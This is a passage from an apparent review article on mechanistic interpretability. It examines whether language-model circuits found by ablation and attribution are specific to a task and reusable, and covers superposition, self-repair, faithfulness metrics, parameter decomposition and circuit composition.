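The result in the first row depends on the control. Ablating an EAP-IG circuit of components did much more damage than ablating a random set, but almost no more than ablating another task's circuit. The RelP gap of 5.4 points comes from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points, but it was close to zero in the other three models.

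The component circuits overlapped heavily, with an average Jaccard index of 0.56 between different tasks under EAP-IG. In the Gemma models, the circuits for logical expressions and IOI were identical. But some of this overlap was unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of its components contains about 24. Nearly all of the components EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. If two circuits each include 22 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 18, so the Jaccard index between their sets of blocks is at least 0.69 whatever the tasks are.

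The size of these circuits also limits what ablation can show. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and ablating all of them would ruin performance on almost any task. If ablating another circuit already reduces accuracy on a task to its minimum, ablating the task's own circuit cannot do more damage, so the difference between the two must be near zero. The researchers also tested smaller circuits. With a few exceptions, component circuits containing 5% of the model still showed little specificity, but at 1% the addition circuit was specific in most models.

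The random control has a related problem. Li and Subramani meant it to have the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks as each circuit, using only components outside that circuit. But the EAP-IG circuits contain more than half of each model's MLP blocks, so too few are left for a full match. Part of the 56% may therefore reflect the difference between losing MLP blocks and losing attention heads.

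**Components found in only one circuit.** A circuit that shares components with others might still contain some that are specific to its task. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani ablated the components that appeared in only one of the two circuits. They used a stricter definition of a circuit here, keeping only components that ranked in the top 10% on every prompt. For most tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they came from. Addition was the only clear exception among the six tasks. Ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so a circuit of whole components can be specific to its task.

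### What the shared components do

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, appeared in the circuits of all six tasks. Unlike in the Gemma models, the number of MLP blocks in each circuit did not force this overlap, since random sets of the same sizes would share about three. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared blocks do general work, such as retrieving stored knowledge or mapping tokens into a useful form, but they did not test this.

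The three shared attention heads were examined on 16 prompts from each task. Head L4H10 (head 10 in layer 4) sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Researchers call such a head an attention sink.

L15H18 looks more useful because it attended mainly to the words and numbers that the task depended on. At the final position, it gave 34% of its attention to the digits in additions, 47% to the values in logical expressions and 47% to the names in IOI. L9H21 split its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it favoured the answer labels. These patterns suggest that L15H18 retrieves relevant information whatever the task, but attention weights show only where a head attends. The researchers did not test what L15H18 copies or whether later components use its output in the same way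 across tasks.

### Neurons and features are specific but not consistent

Circuits of neurons overlapped little between tasks. The Jaccard index was at most 0.19 for every pair except the two ARC tasks, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. Those two come from the same benchmark, so their greater overlap is consistent with neurons being more specialised than whole blocks.

But the neurons also changed from one prompt to the next. Median reuse was about 4%, so the task's circuit leaves out roughly 96% of the neurons that rank highly on a typical prompt. Ablating the shared neurons still cut the model's accuracy by about half. However, an engineer who copied only those neurons would leave out most of what the model uses on any given example.

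The researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which should correspond more closely to concepts than neurons do. The features were about as specific as neurons, with an average gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy, against 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. The circuits were also much smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. But average reuse rose only from 9.4% for neurons to 17.3% for features, and most of that increase came from addition. Component reuse was at least 91% on every task in this model.

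A larger dictionary of features did not improve reuse on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. The features also missed part of the model's activity, up to 53% of the variation in one layer. The researchers left that part in place during ablation, so the experiment covers only the computation that the features capture.

Keeping only the units that recur across prompts can miss the ones that matter for the task. On IOI, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top features for each individual prompt made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

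Li and Subramani measured how consistently a model uses the same circuit components across a task's prompts, using ten checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model. They counted only components that appeared in the circuits of at least 95% of a task's prompts. Reuse was 44–67% within the first 32 billion training tokens, then fell to 26% or less for most of the remaining run. The model was still near chance on several tasks for much of this time, so the early circuits may be consistent without being useful.

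### The circuit depends on the attribution method

EAP-IG and RelP often identified different units as important. For the same task in the same model, their component circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, less than half the index between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For neurons, the index between methods was 0.16.

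EAP-IG also selected more MLP blocks and more units from early layers, while RelP selected more attention heads. The contrast between components and neurons held under both methods, and also when the researchers replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros. That contrast is therefore fairly robust, but the set of components in any particular circuit depends on the method.

For neurons, the two methods gave largely different lists, yet ablating either list did about the same damage. Each list probably captures only part of what the model needs. This is a problem for reuse, because an engineer needs a definite list of parts to copy.

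### What this does to the evidence from overlap

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of overlap, including the comparison of IOI and Colored Objects, did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This is a fair criticism of the overlap percentages, but it weakens the rest of the evidence less.

Merullo and colleagues traced only attention heads, but most of the components shared by all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B are MLP blocks. Each circuit in that model contains roughly 30 to 45 attention heads, and only three heads appear in all six circuits. Merullo and colleagues also found much less overlap with the tasks on years and capital cities, which suggests that the heads shared by IOI and Colored Objects are not needed for every task. Most importantly, they predicted how the shared heads would behave on Colored Objects and confirmed the prediction with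 an intervention.

The same distinction applies to the studies of numbers. Only ablating the same heads on a task without numbers could show whether the heads Lan and colleagues ablated are specific to arithmetic. The patching experiments of Feucht and colleagues are stronger evidence of specificity, because a component that merely kept the model running would not turn a patched sum into the right month.

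Li and Subramani also offer a more favourable reading of their results. Training may push models towards operations that work in many settings, such as finding a relevant word and linking it to another. A model could then handle a new task by reusing these operations instead of learning a new circuit. On this view, having components that are not specific to one task is part of how models generalise, and these shared components deserve study in their own right.

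De Varda and colleagues found that models with more overlap between number formats also did better in some of those formats, which fits this idea but is only a correlation. General-purpose operations would also help with reuse, since a part that serves many tasks is more useful than one that serves a single task. But a component can appear in every circuit without performing a well-defined operation. The attention sink L4H10, for example, appears in all six circuits but would not be useful for building new ones.

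To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test whether components are specific to an operation, such as copying, rather than to a task. The six tasks here can't be used for that test because each combines several operations that nobody has separated. The RelP results do contain one hint. CopyColors and the two ARC tasks shared many components, with an index of 0.46 to 0.86, and all three use multiple-choice questions, so the shared components may be handling that format.

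### Different circuits for variants of one task

A task's circuit can also change when its prompts change only slightly. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt might state that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, then ask what box D contains. The variants changed the number of items, the wording or the kind of name, but not the task.

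The researchers found a separate circuit for each variant, consisting of the top 5% of edges, and tested it on other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the target variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain. They tested 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Result | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
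|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit works on the other variant | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit works on the other variant | 7 | 0.45 |

Most circuits were therefore less general than their task names suggest. In Qwen, the circuit for retrieving the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. However, the totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. All nine pairs for sequence completion transferred in both directions.

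The last column gives another reason to be cautious about overlap, since pairs that transferred in both directions had almost the same median index as pairs that transferred in only one. The index counts how many edges two circuits share, but a circuit may fail on a new variant because it lacks a few crucial edges.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can have a high faithfulness score even if it combines two mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit found on addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than having no circuit at all. A circuit found on entity binding scored 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

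The search had largely combined two circuits, so these last two scores do not show that the tasks share a mechanism. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% from both. The search did not always combine the circuits this way. With a cruder attribution method, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks worked on addition but hardly at all on entity binding.

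The researchers propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups prompts before searching for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per cluster. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The method was less reliable at separating variants of the same task. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, it mostly put the two variants in separate clusters, and in four of the seven the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. On the other pairs, it did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping did.

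Two different circuits do not always mean that the model has two mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which one task has several faithful circuits with little overlap. Suppose two sets of edges make nearly the same contribution to the model's logits, differing by at most δ for any token. If the correct answer leads every other token by more than 2δ, swapping one set for the other cannot change the answer. With a lead of 2 and a δ of 0.9, for example, the lead is still at least 0.2 after the swap. This result uses a linear approximation of the model and assumes that such redundant sets exist, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

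Some evidence suggests redundancy in real models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points to backup heads, which contribute more when researchers ablate the heads that normally perform the task. It also cites the circuit in Gemma 2B that matches verbs to their subjects. This circuit is highly consistent between English and Spanish prompts, despite the large difference between them, because in both languages it relies on the same direction to represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

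The failed transfers suggest that a single circuit often doesn't work on its own across the whole task, so redundancy may make reuse harder. An engineer would need to test an extracted circuit on many variants of the task, or combine circuits from several variants, which would make the reused component larger.

### The same head in different roles

Even if two tasks use the same heads, those heads may respond to different information in each task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models prompts about three possible arrows between points: A to B, B to C, and A to C. One instruction asked whether the first two arrows were both present, and another asked only about the arrow from A to C. The facts stayed the same, so any change inside the model had to come from the instruction.

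The researchers shifted the output of one head by a fixed amount and measured how later components responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the instruction raised the effect of the first chosen head on the third from 0.0107 to 0.0238. The first head's effect on the second went from −0.0145 to almost zero. The pattern of effects also changed in four other models from different families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

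The researchers then changed the task inside Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B without changing the prompt. They computed the average difference between activations on prompts about the second fact and prompts about the first. When a prompt asked about the first fact, they added this vector to the residual stream at an early layer. When it asked about the second, they subtracted it. Both models switched answers on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers. Random edits changed none of their answers.

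Two later heads, H2 and H3, also switched to responding mainly to the second fact. That fact's share of H3's total response to changes in the facts rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen. But restoring either head to its original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so these heads were not the main reason the answer changed.

These results do not show that the heads perform different operations in the two tasks. A head that copies whichever fact an earlier component has marked would respond to different facts under different instructions, just as a sorting function returns different lists for different inputs. Other results are harder to explain this way. The researchers fine-tuned both models on graph tasks and applied the same shift to H2 in two contexts. H3 responded 1.4 to 1.5 times as strongly when the fact could affect the answer. The effect of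 a head's output therefore depends on what else is in the stream.

A specification for a reusable head would have to state what the head reads and writes, which signal selects the information it reads, and when later components act on the result.

### Editing a model through its circuits

Model editing is meant to change one fact or behaviour without affecting the rest. If every task depends on the same MLP blocks, editing those blocks could have side effects throughout the model. Li and Subramani raise this concern about methods that modify particular weight matrices. They think it applies less to methods that shift activations along one direction, since those do not alter a whole component.

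Ablation may exaggerate the danger, however. Setting a block's output to zero removes everything the block does, whereas an edit can make a small change that barely affects other tasks. The method in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* trains a small update to the weight matrices in a fact's circuit. Accuracy changed by 0.10% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.24% on CommonsenseQA. Similar training of the whole model changed these scores by 0.34% and 1.24%. The paper tested only one edit at a time, so it does not show whether thousands of edits would interfere through the heads they share.

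The choice of circuit also affected whether the edit worked. The paper compared four sets of weights on 1,000 edits to GPT-2 Large. The tests included direct questions about the new fact and questions that required combining it with other facts.

| Weights updated | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 26% | 15% |
| All MLP blocks | 59% | 26% |
| Whole model | 61% | 39% |
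| The fact's circuit | 73% | 68% |

The poor result for random edges shows that the circuits contain useful places to edit. It does not show that each fact needs its own circuit, because a circuit for another fact might have worked just as well. This is plausible because the 200 editing circuits in the same paper overlap more than random sets do. All 200 come from one kind of task, recalling linked facts, so their overlap is evidence that circuits for this task share components, but not that those components are specific to it.

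A direct test would be to edit one fact through the circuit found for another. If this worked, it would support the paper's idea of storing circuits for later edits. It would also mean that the circuits identify components used to recall facts in general, so the update itself would have to make an edit specific to one fact.

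## Why is it hard to separate one circuit from the rest of a network?

Ablating one component can harm several otherwise unrelated tasks when the network stores their features in the same dimensions, because removing one feature disturbs the others.

### Superposition

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. A network can still represent three features in it by placing their directions 120 degrees apart:

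- f₁ = (1, 0)
- f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the activation is (1, 0). Reading feature 1 gives 1, but reading feature 2 or 3 gives −0.5 instead of 0, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. This error is called interference. ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes it, so the network can store three features in two dimensions without error if only one is present at a time. If two are present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three are present, they cancel out.

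Now suppose a researcher deletes feature 1 by removing everything along its direction, which sets the first coordinate to zero.

| Features present | Feature read | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Deleting feature 1 weakens feature 2 by a quarter when feature 2 occurs alone, and removes features 2 and 3 entirely when they occur together. Performance would therefore drop even on a task that never uses feature 1.

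Networks learn such arrangements by themselves. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for many more features.

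Circuits can overlap in the same way. The small networks could also compute absolute values on features in superposition, which led Elhage and colleagues to suggest that real networks noisily simulate larger, sparser ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical construction that fits 64 simple circuits into layers of 21 neurons. Groups of eight circuits can share the same neurons because only one circuit is active at a time. Although the circuits do separate jobs, ablating a shared neuron would damage all eight in its group.

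Superposition also helps explain neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as the neuron for cats and cars that Olah and colleagues found. If the two coordinates in the example above are neurons, all three features affect the first and two affect the second. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that these polysemantic neurons and superposition are related but not the same. If two features are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features without superposition. Rotating the coordinates would separate those two features, but no rotation can give each of three features in a plane its own axis.

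Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the regular shapes in these toy networks carry over to real models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that the shapes researchers have found in language models differ from those in the toy networks. In one of its examples, the arrangement of features for months follows how often they are active together. Researchers therefore have to measure the interference between two features in a real model.

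### Self-repair

Ablation can also do less damage than expected. Wang and colleagues saw backup heads compensate for ablated ones in the IOI circuit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

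Later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less. When a layer in the middle of the model was ablated, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributes 1 point lowers the logit by only about 0.3 points.

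McGrath and colleagues found the backup effect in a model trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random units. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads came from dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that can cope with the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of the models. They define self-repair as the change in the logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token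 to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

Part of this effect has nothing to do with backup components. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the final residual stream by dividing it by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the divisor changes from S to S′, the change in the logit is:

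Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and ablating it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The difference of 0.19 counts as self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

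Self-repair can mislead anyone who wants to extract a circuit. A search based on ablation may leave out a component that produces most of the behavior in the intact model, because a backup compensates when that component is ablated. Similarly, if ablating one task's circuit doesn't hurt performance on a second task, the intact model may still use that circuit for the second task. Ablation remains informative because the compensation is usually partial, but a small effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

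### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

Even with perfect measurements, there might be no single correct circuit to extract. A behaviour's explanation is identifiable if only one circuit and one algorithm fit the behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* showed theoretically that a task can have several faithful circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

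The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check passes. These algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

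The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers removed different combinations of neurons and connections and ran what remained as a separate network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of each circuit's neurons and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit.

They also tried the opposite approach, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways in total to match their steps to neurons.

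The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits while searching only the last few layers, which have at most three neurons each.

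The totals probably overstate how many different mechanisms exist. The search counted every circuit that worked, even those with unnecessary parts, so two circuits that differed by one useless connection counted as two. The networks are also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently.

Having several valid circuits is less of a problem for building than for explaining, since an engineer needs only one that works, and all 85 XOR circuits ran on their own. But circuits that agree on the prompts used to find them may differ on others, as the failed transfers between task variants suggest. Reusing a single step, such as an AND gate from the XOR network, is even harder, because one valid interpretation may have that gate at a neuron where another has a different gate.

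### Faithfulness scores depend on the test

Researchers usually choose between candidate circuits by their faithfulness, but the score depends heavily on how they measure it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method. They then retested the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

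| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Use outputs from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was clear only for whole components |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
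| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Higher |

The last change involves only arithmetic. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2 points. Both average 2.5 points, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. But if the researcher divides the margins for each prompt first, the results are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

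The score also varied between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but differ from it on many individual prompts. This is a serious problem for reuse, because a reused circuit has to work each time.

The type of ablation also changes what the circuit has to contain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true circuit is known. The program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero breaks the program. Three automatic search methods recovered the circuit perfectly, but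 only when the researchers compared the results with the version of the circuit that matched the type of ablation used.

Average values can also supply the information that a name should come next in an IOI prompt, so a circuit tested with averages doesn't need to include the components that compute it. A receiver might not supply that information, so the engineer would have to either copy the averages along with the circuit or use zero ablation to find the missing components.

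### Are neurons a better unit?

Whole heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, so some of these problems might come from dividing the network in the wrong places. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have dismissed neurons too quickly. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent".

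Earlier comparisons used the numbers that an MLP block writes to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons inside the block, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP, the attribution method described in the previous section, made them smaller still. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them almost destroyed it. These circuits were as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, and they did not require an auxiliary network or a model trained to be sparse.

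The 200 neurons are not a complete circuit, however, because the test ablated only MLP neurons and left all the attention heads working. The connections were also much less sparse than the neurons. In a separate test that removed connections, the researchers had to keep about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness. All the sentences came from four templates, so the result doesn't contradict Li and Subramani's finding that neuron circuits are specific to a task but vary between prompts for that task.

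The researchers also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons and sorted the 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, multiplying the neurons' activity by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. One "say a capital" neuron had a similar role across 50 questions, and in most of them changing its activity could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

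These experiments show that a few neurons can control a step of reasoning, but not that the neurons do nothing else. One neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The researchers changed the neurons' activity only inside the original model. Reusing the neurons elsewhere would also require the weights that connect them.

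### Splitting the weights into parts

Another approach, called parameter decomposition, looks for mechanisms in the weights themselves, without assuming that each one matches a neuron or a head. It expresses a network's weights as a sum of simpler parts, only a few of which matter for any given input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there.

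The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treated each part as a full set of weights for the network. This takes a lot of memory because every part is as large as the model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses smaller parts. Each is a matrix made from two vectors, u and v, and its output for an input x is (v·x)u. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes v as the direction the part reads and u as the direction it writes.

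A matrix can be split into more parts than it has dimensions, so the parts can represent mechanisms in superposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, can't produce more parts than dimensions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) both recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues report that earlier researchers also applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 Small, but without testing it against the most damaging ablations.

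SPD trains an auxiliary network to give every part an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. SPD tries to make as few parts important as possible while keeping the model's output the same when it ablates the others in random combinations. This is stricter than ablating all the unimportant parts together. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, but ablating only one changes it, so SPD has to count both as important.

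Bushnaq and colleagues made this test harder by searching for the combinations that do the most damage. They applied their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 parts, of which the model uses an average of 205 at each token.

Many of the parts have recognisable roles, but they don't follow the boundaries between attention heads. One head in the second layer looks like a previous-token head, but several other heads also attend to recent tokens. Ablating a single part of the query matrix greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and the effect spanned several heads. Copying only the most obvious previous-token head would therefore miss some of the mechanism.

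The decomposition does not fully capture the model. When the researchers kept only the parts with some importance at each token, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training. The output stayed fairly close to the original when the search for damaging ablations ran for 20 steps, but not when it ran for 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but the result leaves some doubt about whether the unimportant parts are unused.

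Parameter decomposition does not solve the identifiability problem either. When the researchers repeated the process from different random starting points, the best-matching parts had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The researchers also edited some parts by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which they describe as a proof of concept.

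Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the weights needed for chosen inputs and leave the rest as one large remainder. They used this method to extract a working submodel for CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, from the same four-layer model. The submodel contains only the 1,638 parts they found for CSS. Its predictions on CSS were similar to the original model's, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, where 0 means identical predictions. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested, and on English text the submodel often just predicted "the".

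The 1,638 parts could run without the rest of the model, but many of them also process other text, so the researchers could not simply remove them all to make the original model forget CSS. They looked for parts that were often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Ablating such parts individually harmed predictions on CSS and left predictions on other languages unchanged.

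The researchers then decomposed a 12-layer model, about the size of GPT-2 Small, on two common lines of Python. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Ablating the parts specific to one line stopped the model from completing that line correctly and barely affected other text. When they decomposed the model using only the two lines, without ordinary text to show what else the parts did, ablating the resulting parts had large side effects.

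They also recombined parts. In two pairs of parts, each with one part for "np" and one for "pd", they swapped the directions the parts write and left the directions the parts read unchanged. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is a stronger test than ablation because the method had not trained the parts to work in new combinations.

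This experiment is also the closest of these to reusing parts, but the task was easy. The model had memorised two short completions, and the researchers tried the swap only on these two pairs. The swapped parts also stayed in their original model, where the later layers could already use both outputs. Another model might represent "np" and "pd" along different directions. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that if a network has several mechanisms for the same task, their method may find only some of them and leave the rest in the remainder.

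## Can circuits be combined within one model?

Swapping "np" and "pd" recombined pieces of two memorised completions. To build something new, an engineer would have to join circuits for two separate operations to produce a third operation. This is easiest to try in the model where both circuits formed, because they already share a residual stream and coordinates.

### Early studies with masks

Researchers first asked whether networks use different weights for different operations. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested this, and whether a network reuses the same weights when it repeats an operation. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a separate mask for each operation to select which individual weights to keep. The training favoured masks that gave correct answers with few weights. Inverting a mask removes the weights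 it kept, which shows what the network can do without them.

One network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, with an extra input that selected the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the input and output layers but fewer in between, so the network had specialised to some extent. When the researchers kept only the addition weights and set the extra input to multiplication, a simple feedforward network still tended to add the numbers.

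Other networks received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d. They learned addition twice instead of reusing one adder. Removing every weight that the feedforward network needed for a + b cut its accuracy on that sum to 20%, while accuracy on c + d stayed at 94%. In an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, the figures were 2% and 100%. Another network learned to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged differently for each task. Only its first layer needed to change, but it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of unused ones.

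Csordás and colleagues suggest that the hard part is moving the data. To use one adder for both sums, a network would have to move c and d to where the adder takes its inputs a and b, in the same representation, and then send the result to a different output. Ordinary weights transform data whenever they move it. Attention heads are better suited to moving information, which may partly explain why the IOI and Colored Objects tasks can share heads.

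The researchers also trained an LSTM and a transformer to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as "JUMP JUMP". They then trained masks on a subset of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in combinations. If the network had one rule for "twice", the mask would have to keep it for the other verbs, and "jump twice" should still work. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply, which suggests that some weights are specific to particular combinations. However, mask training favors a small set of weights that is sufficient for the training examples, so it may discard parts of a general rule that are unnecessary for those examples.

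Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for the steps of a task instead. Their networks received four images, each containing two shapes, and had to pick the one that broke a rule. In one version, the rule was that one shape had to be inside the other and touching it. A network could check these two conditions separately or compare each image with a stored template of the whole pattern.

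The researchers trained a mask to find a subnetwork for "inside". If the network computes "inside" separately, this subnetwork should detect when one shape is not inside the other, but not when the shapes don't touch. Removing it from the full network should leave a network that detects when the shapes don't touch, but not when one is not inside the other. The researchers found this pattern in many of their image networks and in BERT-Small, a small language model that had to find sentences with subject-verb mismatches such as "the picture interest people". The separation was often incomplete. In image networks trained on the number of shapes and whether they touched, "touching" seemed to have a small subnetwork of its own, while "number" was spread more widely.

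Training a mask might produce some of this pattern by itself, so Lepori and colleagues repeated the search in randomly initialised networks. All but three of their results differed significantly from this control. Pretraining made the separation more reliable in the language model but had no clear benefit for images.

The two studies are compatible because, as Lepori and colleagues point out, the earlier one did not look for a general step such as "repeat". Neither study tried to join steps to perform a new task, which is harder than separating the steps of a task the network has already learned.

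### Circuits for ten string operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, did try to join circuits. They trained a transformer on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, six of which take a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

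The other four take two strings. Append and prepend join them in opposite orders, and remove-first and remove-second each return only one of them.

The model has 58 million parameters. Its encoder reads the input, and its decoder writes the output one token at a time, using cross-attention heads to fetch information from the encoder. The model trained on about 83,000 examples covering all ten operations and combinations of them. It then scored between 94% and 100% on the six operations in the table, and between 83% and almost 100% on the other four.

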